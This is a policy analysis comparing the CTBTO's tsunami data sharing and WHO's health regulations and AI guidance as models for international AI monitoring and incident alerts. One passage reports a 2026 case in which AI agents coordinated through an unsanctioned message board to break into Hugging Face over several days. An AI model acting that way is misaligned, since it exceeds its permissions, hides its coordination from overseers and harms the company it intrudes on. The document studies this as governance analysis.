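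Seventy-eight of the network's stations detected the earthquake off Sumatra on 26 December 2004. CTBTO (2005) reported that the data centre's first automatic list of events included it about two hours later. The analysts' bulletins for that day and the next contained 1,054 aftershocks. Underwater microphones near Diego Garcia, an island in the Indian Ocean, recorded the tsunami itself. Infrasound stations there and in Palau picked up sound from two places, one near the epicentre and one near the highest mountains in Aceh, whose shaking may have produced the sound.

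India, one of the worst-hit countries, could not receive this data because it had not signed the treaty. Indonesia and Thailand had signed, had receiving centres and got the data, but they were also badly hit. The Indian Ocean had no international tsunami warning system, though the Pacific had had one since 1965. Sharing the data more widely would have done little good without centres that could turn a seismic signal into a warning and get it to people on the beaches.

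### A trial, then a standard contract

At a special session on 4 March 2005, the Commission told its secretariat to test which data would help warning organisations recognised by UNESCO, whose oceanographic commission coordinates tsunami warning. The Commission required any contribution to be consistent with the treaty and its own founding resolution, and specified that the work "must not divert or change the task" of building and testing the verification system (CTBTO, 2005).

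That clause addressed some members' fear that the organisation would become a disaster warning service while the treaty was still short of ratifications. Brazil and Argentina had a more tactical objection, arguing that continuous data would let the United States enjoy the treaty's main benefit without ratifying it. Most other signatories were unconvinced, and China and Israel, usually cautious about confidentiality, did not oppose the release. Cost was a smaller obstacle. The Arms Control Association reported a confidential estimate that supplying raw data from some stations would cost at least $250,000 a year, when the Commission's annual budget was $105 million.

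The secretariat sent data on a trial basis to centres in Japan, Hawaii and Malaysia, among others. In November 2006 the Commission made the arrangement regular. According to CTBTO (2006), the organisations in the trial had confirmed that the data helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and issue warnings faster.

CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) allows a warning centre to use the data only for tsunami warning. The centre must not pass the data on, but it can publish warnings based on them. Neither side pays the other. CTBTO's Preparatory Commission takes no responsibility for the quality or timeliness of the data, gives priority to verification, and at the time did not staff its operations around the clock. The agreement ends immediately if UNESCO withdraws its approval of the centre. If the test-ban treaty enters into force, the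 first conference of its parties can decide whether the permanent organisation will take over the agreement.

Japan signed the first formal agreement in August 2008, and Philstar's *RP, Australia sign tsunami warning agreements* (2008) reported the next two, with the Philippines and Australia, a month later. By December 2025, when Peru signed, CTBTO (2025) counted agreements with 23 centres in 22 countries. The countries include the United States and Russia, but not India or China. All 22 have signed the treaty, although the 2006 rules require UNESCO's approval rather than a signature.

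### How much it helped

The most specific evidence of a benefit comes from the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, when about 20 of the network's stations sent data to warning centres around the Pacific. The Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Contributes Data to Post-Earthquake Tsunami Warning* quotes a CTBTO press release that called these data the fastest and most reliable available, with a lead of up to three minutes over other sources. That figure is the CTBTO's own, and it is a maximum. Three minutes could save many lives on a coast close to the earthquake, but they matter much less far away. The tsunami from Chile's 1960 earthquake, for example, took about 23 hours to reach Japan.

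There are good technical reasons to think the CTBTO's network brings at least some benefit to tsunami warning. Masahiro Yamamoto of the Japan Meteorological Agency, who had earlier helped build the network, explained them in the CTBTO's newsletter in 2005. Other seismic networks were unevenly spread and sent their data over the internet, which was unreliable. The CTBTO's stations covered the globe more evenly, had their own communications links, and used instruments that could measure the full size of a very large earthquake.

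The service still depends on working stations, but the tsunami agreements provide no money to maintain them. Under the treaty, host countries pay to run their auxiliary seismic stations, which some developing countries struggle to do. Two such stations in Indonesia resumed operations only in 2025, during a repair effort supported by the European Union and several governments.

### Fukushima, whales and volcanoes

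The next extension took days rather than two years. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. The IAEA and WHO asked for the CTBTO's data on 17 March, and the CTBTO soon announced that it had begun sharing measurements and analysis with both. Sixty-three of its radionuclide stations were then running, and the first to detect material from the plant had done so on 15 March. The United Nations (2022) judged the data useful for global surveillance.

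Fukushima also led to more permanent cooperation between the agencies. CTBTO's *The 11 March Japan disaster* records that in 2012 the organisation joined the committee through which the IAEA coordinates international agencies in radiation emergencies. It also signed a working arrangement with the IAEA. Each of the three bodies kept its own role, with the CTBTO supplying measurements, the IAEA dealing with the nuclear emergency and WHO dealing with the risk to health.

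Scientists have found many other uses for the recordings. The Diego Garcia microphones pick up whale calls, undersea volcanoes and what appear to be icebergs breaking off Antarctica and meteorites hitting the sea. Because sound travels faster in warmer water, the time it takes to cross an ocean can show whether the water is warming. Researchers have also used the network's data to study climate change and predict monsoon rains, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. At the end of 2025, the CTBTO had 28 contracts giving researchers free access to selected data, with 60 users in 13 countries.

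Using the network for tsunami warning may also lead to its use for monitoring volcanoes. The standard tsunami contract covers seismic and underwater sound data but not infrasound. However, Aliaga points out in a 2025 poster on UNESCO's tsunami programme that the agreement between UNESCO and the CTBTO refers to all the network's seismic and sound data. Warning centres that also watch volcanoes should therefore be able to receive infrasound.

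Even so, the members gave up very little in the tsunami decision, because they only let new users receive an existing stream of data. No state had to report anything new or admit anyone, and the Commission did not have to install new sensors. Governments hosting auxiliary stations could still refuse to share those stations' continuous data. The only new duties, such as confidentiality, fell on the warning centres that had asked for the data. The IAEA's Additional Protocol was much harder to agree on because it required governments to reveal more about themselves.

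### What AI governance could borrow

The CTBTO holds no comparable data on AI, because training a model causes no distinctive earthquake, underwater sound or radioactive gas. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, recommends tracking chips and suggests physical inspections and continuous monitoring to check what data centres can do, but the CTBTO has no instruments for this.

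No published proposal appears to make the CTBTO the host for AI monitoring. The closest, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), rejects giving the IAEA extra AI duties and proposes a new AI treaty organisation. This organisation would model its dealings with industry on those of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, and the design of its monitoring on the CTBTO's. A "Global AI Monitoring Network" would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any data operators volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important facilities routinely, and others when the data looked suspicious or a member asked.

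The argument draws on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. The treaties provide for remote monitoring eight to nine times as often when an international organisation does the inspecting as when states inspect each other. This is decent evidence that international bodies find continuous monitoring practical, but it is little help in judging whether the method would catch a secret training run. The test-ban network has a good but short record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) lists no known major failures, and the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years* counts fewer than a dozen tests detected since 1996.

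The network can also detect tests in a country that does not cooperate. North Korea has never signed the treaty, but stations in other countries recorded its nuclear tests because seismic waves cross borders. Most of the data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues want would have to come from governments and companies, and a developer with something to hide would not volunteer it. Electricity use is harder to conceal but, like a count of chips, does not show what the chips are being used for.

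The plan improves on the CTBTO in one respect, because unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically. Under the test-ban treaty, a state has to request an inspection and at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members have to approve it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states rarely ask for such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. Governments would presumably fight hard over what counted as unusual computing activity.

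The CTBTO's practice of sending all its data to every signatory would be difficult to copy for AI. Seismic recordings reveal little about the host country's industry, yet even they caused arguments about confidentiality. Daley warns that a series of summary reports from a data centre could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's supply of computing power is. Better AI would let rivals extract more from old data. He wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else, though he admits nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

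An AI data centre would therefore probably have to keep the raw records to itself and send members only its findings. A government that distrusts the CTBTO's analysts can examine the same signals itself. Members of an AI body would have to trust its findings, or at least the method that produced them, and its staff would face accusations of bias that the CTBTO can mostly avoid.

The tsunami arrangement is a better precedent for alerts about AI incidents. A central office could send technical warnings to national cybersecurity agencies, which would decide what to tell the public, just as each country issues its own tsunami warnings. But seismometers send their data automatically, while an alert about a stolen model would depend on someone noticing the theft and being willing to report it.

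An AI body could also copy the CTBTO's help for poorer members. Since 2022, through the National Data Centres for All programme, 17 signatories have set up or revived a national centre to analyse the network's data, and 19 have received equipment. An AI body could give governments similar tools for reading its reports, but it would need different teachers, since the CTBTO's expertise is mainly in seismology, acoustics and radioactivity.

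Scientists from different countries worked together on monitoring before their governments agreed to ban nuclear tests. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that the treaty's negotiators later used. Daley thinks AI needs the same kind of joint testing, but in short rounds, because 20 years is too long to wait. Laboratories, chip makers and government agencies could start with unofficial or parallel national exercises that measure what each monitoring system detects, which secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

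## What did WHO gain when its rules were widened to all hazards?

In 2005, WHO's members accepted a duty to report dangerous health events whatever the cause, which was a bigger commitment than the CTBTO's members made over tsunami data. WHO gained a right to be told about far more events, but hardly any power to make governments act on them.

### From a short list of diseases to SARS

The International Health Regulations of 1969 at first covered six diseases, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO had to rely on official government reports, and governments often did not report outbreaks because doing so could hurt trade and tourism. When India reported plague in 1994, other countries cancelled flights and refused Indian goods. Ebola broke out in Zaire a year later, but the regulations did not require a report because Ebola was not on the list.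 In May 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a revision.

Eight years later the revision was still unfinished. WHO had tried replacing the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, such as fever with bleeding, but field trials went badly. A new lung disease, later called SARS, appeared in southern China in November 2002. China gave WHO its first official report on 11 February 2003, after rumours of the outbreak had spread abroad.

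The regulations did not authorise WHO to publicise an outbreak like SARS on its own authority or to tell travellers where not to go. WHO issued a global alert anyway on 12 March 2003. In April it advised people to postpone unnecessary trips to several places, including Hong Kong, Beijing and Toronto. Canada protested, and WHO withdrew the advice on Toronto within a week. The outbreak was over by early July, after killing 774 people.

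In May 2003, during the SARS outbreak, the Assembly approved what WHO was already doing by asking the Director-General to use unofficial reports and to alert other countries when necessary. The German broadcaster DW describes the emergency procedure that followed in 2005 as a response to SARS and H5N1 bird flu.

WHO's response to SARS is a limited precedent for a secretariat that wants to act on AI first and get permission later. WHO's method was new, but contagious disease is at the centre of its mandate. If it issued a warning about a stolen AI model, it would have to justify acting on that subject as well as its method, and the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that there are limits to the subjects WHO can address. WHO's success against SARS also made it easier for members to approve what it had done, and they might have been less forgiving after an expensive false alarm.

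### What the 2005 rules require

The new regulations took effect in June 2007. They define disease as an illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could significantly harm people. An *event* is a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that could lead to it. The amended regulations, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), keep both definitions.

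Annex 2 contains a flow chart for deciding what to report. Governments must always report four diseases: smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
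4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

Two yes answers are enough to require a report. The 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO starts only after the government has made this assessment. Several countries, including Russia, India and the United States, later proposed a 48-hour limit on the assessment, according to a compilation by WHO (2023). The amended article on notification has no such limit.

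The regulations also made WHO's use of unofficial reports permanent, and they require countries to report some risks outside their own borders. For example, a country that finds a dangerous infection in an arriving traveller should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. If a government hides an outbreak, its neighbours may therefore report it.

WHO generally keeps a government's own notification from other states at first. It can share the information once it has declared an emergency or confirmed international spread, or if there is evidence that the country cannot contain the problem.

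To declare a public health emergency of international concern, the Director-General must find that an event is extraordinary, endangers other states "through the international spread of disease", and may need a coordinated response. If the affected government disagrees, the two sides have 48 hours to agree. After that, the Director-General can consult the expert committee and decide without the government's consent.

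### The dispute over deliberate releases

The phrase "irrespective of origin or source" was a compromise. The United States and others wanted the regulations to mention deliberate releases of biological, chemical or radiological material. Some governments, including Iran, did not want WHO drawn into weapons and security disputes, where it could lose its reputation for neutrality. The final text leaves out the word "deliberate" but covers the illness that an attack would cause. When the United States accepted the regulations, it formally stated its understanding that they cover deliberate releases. Iran objected that the negotiators had declined to include this.

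The compromise works because WHO can respond to an attack without establishing that it was deliberate. Doctors treat anthrax in much the same way no matter who spread it. Questions of blame would be harder to avoid in an AI alert system, because stopping a misused model may depend on who is running it and on whose computers.

### Nine emergencies, all caused by viruses

WHO has declared nine emergencies since the regulations took effect.

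| Declared | Emergency | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | H1N1 influenza | August 2010 |
| May 2014 | Polio | Continuing |
| August 2014 | Ebola in West Africa | March 2016 |
| February 2016 | Zika and related birth defects | November 2016 |
| July 2019 | Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo | June 2020 |
| January 2020 | COVID-19 | May 2023 |
| July 2022 | Mpox | May 2023 |
| August 2024 | Mpox, new variant | September 2025 |
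| May 2026 | Ebola (Bundibugyo virus) in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | Continuing |

Mental Floss' *8 Times the World Health Organization Declared a Public Health Emergency* notes that chemical and radioactive events also qualify, but that every declaration on its list concerned a viral disease. The ninth declaration also concerned one. WHO did not even convene an emergency committee over the use of chemical weapons in Syria or the Fukushima nuclear accident. According to *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, committees did meet on MERS, a respiratory disease, and on yellow fever, but WHO declared neither an emergency.

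WHO made the most use of the wider definition in the Zika emergency, which it declared because of clusters of birth defects and nerve disorders before scientists had confirmed that the virus was responsible. The 2005 rules have therefore helped WHO act on diseases it did not yet understand, but WHO has never used them to declare an emergency over anything other than a disease outbreak. Declarations are an incomplete measure of what WHO gained, because governments also report many smaller events that never become emergencies.

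WHO has often been late to declare emergencies. In the Congolese Ebola outbreak that began in 2018, it took about a year. Its expert committee advised against a declaration in April 2019 because it saw no added benefit, although the regulations do not list added benefit as a criterion. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A ‘Signal Of Failure’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that an independent panel on pandemics also criticised the delay over mpox. Cases were rising and a new variant was spreading in 2023, but WHO did not make its second mpox declaration until August 2024. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair, said that by the time of a declaration "we're already acting too late for so many people".

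WHO moved faster in May 2026, when the Director-General declared an emergency before the expert committee had met. There were then ten confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, according to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). But an early alarm is of limited use if responders lack the means to act on it. By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths. The virus had no approved vaccine or treatment when the outbreak began, and WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) names insecurity as the greatest obstacle to expanding the response.

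### Compliance and the 2024 amendments

The 2005 regulations have no penalties and initially had no compliance mechanism. Most countries missed the original 2012 deadline for building the required surveillance and response systems. In January 2020 WHO asked China to verify reports of pneumonia in Wuhan and waited two days for information that was due within 24 hours.

Honest reporting can also harm the country that does it. South Africa promptly told WHO about the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had stopped flights from southern Africa. WHO advised against such bans, but its advice was not binding.

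After COVID-19, governments submitted more than 300 proposals to amend the regulations. They adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. Each country now needs a national authority to coordinate the rules across its government. Resolve to Save Lives' *Transforming the 2024 amendments to WHO's International Health Regulations* lists weak cooperation between sectors and limited access to information systems among the problems the amendments were meant to address. The amendments also changed "may" to "should" in the rule on WHO sharing what it knows with other states when a country refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough.

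The amendments also created a new highest level of alarm, the *pandemic emergency*, and made WHO responsible for facilitating fair access to vaccines and other health products. Only a communicable disease can cause a pandemic emergency, so governments did not extend the all-hazards approach to it. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, stresses that the amendments give WHO no new powers.

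The eleven states that rejected the changes to WHO's health rules included Italy, Israel and the United States, which has since left WHO. The United States rejected them on 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025). A binding duty to report on AI companies would presumably meet more resistance than these modest changes did.

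### Three AI incidents under the health rules

The table applies the four questions to an outbreak of a virus designed with AI help, an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts hospitals in several countries, and a break-in by AI agents at a technology company.

| Question in Annex 2 | Engineered virus | Hospital cyberattack | Break-in at a technology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious public health impact? | Yes | Yes | No |
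| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Probably | The malware may spread, but no disease does | No spread of disease |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Probably | Unlikely | Not for health reasons |
| Must the government report it? | Yes | Arguably | No |

Once people fall ill from an engineered virus, the duty to report clearly applies, whether or not AI helped design it. The duty might apply even earlier, for example if police found the virus in a garage before anyone caught it, because this could count as an occurrence that creates a potential for disease. A lawyer might stretch that wording to cover publishing an AI model that can guide an amateur through making a virus. But governments might then also have to report virology papers, and few would accept that.

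Even in a declared emergency, WHO's recommendations would address the outbreak, not the AI model involved. They can cover people, cargo, vehicles and goods, but the regulations define goods as "tangible products", which excludes model weights. The definition of health measures also excludes "law enforcement or security measures", so an order to take the model offline would probably fall outside the rules. The government should tell WHO the source of the risk where possible, but the regulations don't oblige the AI developer to hand over its logs.

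The rules are harder to apply to the hospital case. Patients who cannot get treatment for a stroke or an infection will get sicker, so a government could reasonably answer yes to the first two questions and notify WHO. But declaring an emergency requires the international spread of disease, and a computer virus does not spread disease when it crosses borders. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, which did not involve AI, disrupted at least 80 hospital and other health trusts in England and hit computers in about 150 countries, but WHO did not declare an emergency.

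WHO could still advise hospitals and might refer the matter to another organisation. The original text of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2005) required it to inform the IAEA immediately if a notification fell within that agency's competence. The 2024 amendments also require it to inform other intergovernmental organisations about notifications within their competence. WHO would tell the IAEA about a leaking reactor, but no organisation has a comparable role for malicious software.

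The third case happened in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a several-day break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The health rules do not apply to this incident because, though it was a serious security breach, it made nobody ill and created no evident potential for disease.

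### Could AI alerts work the same way?

Governments could copy WHO's reporting system without giving the job to WHO. Each country would need an office that answers at any hour, as the health regulations already require. The questions in Annex 2 would also be fairly easy to adapt. Officials could ask whether an AI incident caused serious harm or nearly did, whether it was unexpected, whether the same model or flaw could cause trouble in other countries, and whether other governments were likely to block the product. The answers to the second and third questions would be enough to require a report of the Hugging Face break-in. The theft of a frontier model's weights could go on a list of incidents that governments must always report, as smallpox does under the health regulations.

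An AI version of the rules would need a stricter reporting deadline. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that the agents were its own. A 24-hour limit that started only after a government had finished its assessment might not have shortened that gap. It would be better to start the limit when the company detects the incident, but an international rule would do little without national laws that require companies to tell their governments.

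Unofficial reports would matter even more for AI than they do for health, because the theft of a model causes no illness that doctors and neighbouring countries could notice. Victims, security researchers and employees would need a way to report directly to the alert office. The office would ask the government to verify the report, but it could not send investigators into a company that refused them. Wijk and Greenblatt's team worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total, with the company's cooperation.

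WHO's rules on sharing information would need the most changes. News of an outbreak mostly helps other countries protect themselves, whereas details of an unpatched software flaw could help some of them attack. An AI office might have to warn the countries at risk without explaining exactly how the attack worked, and release the details once a fix was available.

An office handling AI incidents would also need several levels of alert. For most of the period since 2007, the only formal alert WHO could issue was a declaration of emergency. Governments discussed an intermediate alert while negotiating the latest amendments, but they added a higher level instead. Most AI incidents would fall well below any sensible threshold for a global emergency, so an office that could declare only emergencies could not issue alerts about them.

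## Is WHO's work on AI in health a base for a wider role?

WHO has published far more on governing AI than the IAEA or the CTBTO, and since 2024 its advice has covered general-purpose models as well as medical software. None of this advice is binding. Supporters of a wider role could argue that WHO can build on this work to assess AI's effects on mental health, biological risk and safety. Sceptics could argue that the work marks the limit of WHO's role, because WHO advises on AI in its own sector and may lack both the staff and the standing to go further.

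### Advice on medical AI

In June 2021 WHO issued its first global report on AI and health, with six principles that about 20 experts had agreed on. AI should protect people's autonomy, promote their well-being and safety, and be transparent enough to explain. Someone should be accountable for it, and it should serve everyone fairly and be responsive and sustainable. WHO also asked governments to require impact assessments, with independent audits before and after a technology comes into use. The principles have no effect until a government, hospital or company adopts them, although UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) presented them as a way to regulate AI.

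WHO's regulatory considerations followed in October 2023. They grew out of a joint group with the ITU, which had published its own version a year earlier. They suggest, for example, that developers document how they built a system, state its intended use, test it for that use and manage its risks while it is on the market. ITU's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2022) describes itself as a discussion of concepts and expressly not as guidance, a regulatory framework or policy.

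### How far the advice on general-purpose models reaches

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) deals with large multimodal models, which can take in and produce text, images and other kinds of data. WHO also calls these models "general-purpose foundation models". According to WHO (2024), the document contains more than 40 recommendations. WHO revised it in 2025.

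The recommendations cover the company that trains a model, the firm that builds it into a product, and the hospital that buys the product. WHO argues that regulating only the product is not enough, because a hospital cannot correct biased training data or find out how often a model invents facts unless the developer tells it. WHO asks developers to disclose their training data, involve patients and doctors in the design, and use *red teaming*, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It asks governments to audit models early in their development and to require that they be predictable, secure and *corrigible* (able to be corrected by people).

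Most of these requests have little to do with medical devices. WHO acknowledges that most of its findings on development could apply to all general-purpose models, although it intends them for models that people use, or may use, in health care. That condition excludes very few chatbots, since anyone can ask an ordinary chatbot about a rash. WHO suggests that a developer that wants to stay out of medicine could block health questions or attach clear warnings to the answers.

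But WHO asks others to do the work. It sets no minimum standard for corrigibility and offers no auditors. Its section on international governance mentions proposals for a public research body like CERN, a single secure facility for the riskiest AI, and treaties like those on nuclear weapons. It recommends that governments develop international rules together, and that rich countries and large technology companies not write them alone, but it does not propose that WHO become the regulator.

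WHO's 2024 list of risks for developers to address also leaves out some of the most serious ones. Its eight entries are bias, privacy, the treatment of data workers, environmental costs, false information, safety and cybersecurity, the displacement of human knowledge, and exclusive control of the technology. Helping someone make a pathogen could presumably come under safety, but WHO does not name it.

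### Joint projects, outbreak scanning and the 2026 debates

WHO's main partners on AI are the ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency for patents and copyright. The three run the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which was due to hold its third meeting in Hangzhou, China, from 16 to 18 September 2026, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the Global Initiative on AI for Health* (2026). They are developing ways to measure how well medical AI performs and to check that it works. This work is closer to practical testing than anything in the ethics guidance, but it covers only AI in health.

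WHO also gets expertise from collaborating centres, outside institutions it designates to support its programmes. In March 2025 it named the Digital Ethics Centre at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands as its first collaborating centre on the governance of AI for health. The centre can help WHO write guidance and train officials, but being designated does not give it authority over developers.

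WHO also uses AI. Its Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system, developed with the European Commission's research centre, scans news sites and other public sources for signs of outbreaks, and software helps to translate and sort what it finds. WHO released a new version in October 2025, and more than 100 countries use the system. Engineers could probably adapt it to search for reports of AI incidents, but verifying those reports would be difficult. WHO's analysts know how to check a rumour of cholera with a health ministry but have no comparable way to check a rumour that someone has stolen an AI model.

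Member states gave the secretariat its digital mandate in a 2018 resolution. WHO's *Harmonization of regulatory approaches, governance and standards for data, digital health* (2026) describes this as a mandate to provide guidance, promote standards and build capacity for digital health. The report is mostly about health records, data quality and systems that cannot exchange information, and does not cover frontier models or biological misuse. The Director-General sent it to the Executive Board in January 2026, asking the Board only to take note of it and give guidance on the next strategy.

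The Board's debate in February kept to the same subjects. Health Policy Watch's *As WHO Debates Global AI Regulation, States Clash Over 'Data Sovereignty'* reports that the European Union wanted WHO to lead efforts to harmonise rules. Cameroon, speaking for the African Region, was more concerned that foreign companies would take Africans' health data to train AI and sell the resulting products back to them. Barbados called health data a "national asset". These concerns are serious and quite different from those of people who want an inspectorate for frontier AI.

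In May the World Health Assembly included AI clauses in two resolutions. One encourages countries to use AI to detect dangerous side effects of medicines, and the other calls for the proper testing and ethical governance of AI tools that help doctors read scans remotely. Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly* notes that none of the resolutions adopted there is binding. In September WHO (2026) issued recommendations to researchers, ethics committees, regulators, funders and policy-makers on the ethical review of health research involving AI.

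### Does anyone follow the advice?

The evidence of uptake is weak. An ITU (2022) publication endorses WHO's six principles, but the ITU was already WHO's partner in this work, and its publication has no mandatory provisions either. WHO's *Progress made in the implementation of and follow-up to the outcomes* reports that more than 129 countries have national digital strategies, but such a strategy may cover electronic records in detail and include very little on AI.

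*WHO warns Europe’s AI health governance gap is becoming irreversible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that nearly two-thirds of the countries in WHO's European Region use AI in diagnosis, but only one in 12 has a strategy for governing it. This suggests that five years of WHO principles had not led many governments to plan specifically for AI in health. It does not prove that they ignored WHO, since a country can regulate medical AI through its ordinary device laws.

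Similar wording in national rules would not prove that WHO influenced them. *Global AI Governance in Healthcare* (Chakraborty and Karhade, 2024) compares regulation in several jurisdictions with WHO's considerations and ethical principles and looks for common themes. But WHO consulted regulators around the world before it published those considerations, so some of the themes may have come from the regulators. Stronger evidence of WHO's influence would be a regulator that changed a rule and cited WHO as the reason, or a developer that held back a model because it failed a test WHO had recommended.

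### Dangerous research and AI

WHO has a separate body of work on research that could cause an epidemic through an accident or misuse. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences*, from September 2022, advises governments, laboratories, funders and journals on weighing the risks of an experiment before it begins and before anyone publishes the results. The framework is voluntary and appeared two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. WHO's 2024 guidance on laboratory biosecurity mentions AI among the new technologies whose risks laboratories should manage, but it is addressed to the people who run and regulate laboratories.

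AI could add to biological risk in two ways. A chatbot might help someone with little training follow a known procedure and work out why an attempt failed. A *biological design tool*, a model trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, might help an expert design something more dangerous than anything in nature. The 2022 framework suits design tools better, because many of them come from university laboratories that depend on the funders and journals the framework addresses, but a company that trains a chatbot may never apply for a biology grant. WHO does not appear to have set tests for either kind of model.

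WHO's advice on AI may conflict with its advice on biology. In 2024 WHO recommended that governments make foundation models built with public money "widely accessible", as they already do with publicly funded research. It did warn that people can misuse open models, and it wanted public oversight of new ones developed in public facilities. But a government that applied the recommendation to a publicly funded model for designing viruses would be giving away the kind of knowledge that, under the life-sciences framework, funders are supposed to consider carefully. In the same document, WHO worries that the company behind ESMFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, will stop paying to keep it available. That worry is reasonable, but someone responsible for biosecurity would also have asked who should have access to the model's successors.

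WHO does have influence over research on one pathogen, the smallpox virus. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep it. A WHO committee reviews their research plans, WHO teams inspect their safety, and under WHO's rules no other laboratory should hold more than 20 per cent of the virus's genome. This shows that WHO can oversee dangerous work when its members want it to. But the arrangement covers a physical substance at two government-approved sites. Model weights are much more like the virus's full genetic sequence, which has been public since the 1990s, than like the virus itself.

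### Foothold or boundary?

The case for building a wider role on WHO's existing work is strongest in mental health. In 2024 WHO warned that chatbots could become emotionally manipulative, and cited a Belgian man who killed himself after six weeks of intensive conversation with one. It also wanted governments to look at products that fall between medical treatment and "wellness", as many companion apps do. Researchers need surveys, medical records and careful comparisons between groups to find out whether such products make people lonelier or more likely to harm themselves. WHO knows how to organise such studies and could judge the effects without understanding how the model works, but it would need the companies' usage data.

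WHO could extend incident reporting in a similar way. In 1963, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, the World Health Assembly asked countries to collect reports of serious drug reactions. Doctors could use much the same channels to report that a chatbot had persuaded a patient to stop taking insulin. If WHO received reports about one model from several countries, it could alert health ministries. This would cover harm to patients from AI that is not a medical device. The International Health Regulations are poorly suited to such cases.

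WHO's scientists know which steps in producing a pathogen are hard, so they could advise on which model abilities would matter most for biological risk. Other people would have to run the tests, and they would need access to unreleased models, as well as staff who could draw out abilities that a model does not readily show. The test questions would also need protection, because a precise list of the missing steps in making a virus would help someone who wanted to make one. WHO, which normally publishes its guidance for the whole world, would therefore have to work much more like a security agency in this area.

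The staffing of WHO's 2024 guidance supports the boundary reading. Officials from WHO's ethics and digital health teams led the work, and a consultant was the lead writer. The 21 members of the expert group came mainly from universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, and none listed an AI company as an employer. This membership protected the group's independence and gave it plenty of knowledge of ethics, law and health data, but probably little direct experience of training or testing the largest models. Hiring people with that experience would be difficult while WHO is cutting its budget.

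WHO also works slowly by the standards of AI. In its 2024 guidance, it doubted whether large models could perform a wide range of tasks, which now looks wrong. WHO promised to keep the document up to date, but even with a revision every year or so, several generations of models would come out between versions. It is now preparing a strategy meant to cover 2028 to 2033.

WHO's members have not asked for a wider role either. The 2018 resolution is about digital technology in health systems, and the governments that spoke about AI in February 2026 wanted common rules for medical AI or control over their data. Under the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion, WHO could probably study how AI affects people's health but not decide which models companies may build.

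The two readings support different versions of the six AI functions:

| AI function | If health is a foothold | If health is a boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Effects of any AI on mental health, patient safety and biological risk | Benefits and risks of AI in health care |
| Technical standards | Tests of medical and biological answers from general-purpose models | Standards for medical AI |
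| Incident reporting and alert | Harm to health from any AI product | Faults in medical AI |
| Monitoring of compute | None | None |
| Inspection of facilities and models | Advice on biological tests that others carry out | None |
| Assistance to states | Help for health ministries with medical AI, consumer chatbots and biological risk | Help for health ministries with medical AI |

WHO's current work on AI is better described as limited to health than as a base for a wider role. It could still plausibly be a base for assessment and for reports of harm, because both start with people's health, which WHO already knows how to study. The case is much weaker for standards on biological misuse, where WHO would depend on others for access to the models and for testing.

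Members could try the wider role without a new treaty. The draft strategy for 2028 to 2033 goes to the Executive Board in January 2027 and then to the World Health Assembly. Transform Health (2026), a coalition that campaigns on digital health, wants the Assembly to adopt a resolution on health data in May 2027. Governments could use either text to ask WHO for a regular study of companion chatbots, or for a joint assessment of AI and biological risk by its digital and biosecurity staff. WHO would need money for this work, and developers would have to be willing to share their data.

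## Could nuclear inspectors and their tools audit AI compute?

Even a generous reading of WHO's mandate would not cover counting chips or inspecting data centres. The IAEA has no legal authority over ordinary data centres either, but its inspectors already visit guarded industrial sites and check whether the contents match the owner's declaration. They could probably learn to count AI chips fairly quickly, but finding out what the chips had computed would be much harder.

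### How inspectors account for nuclear material

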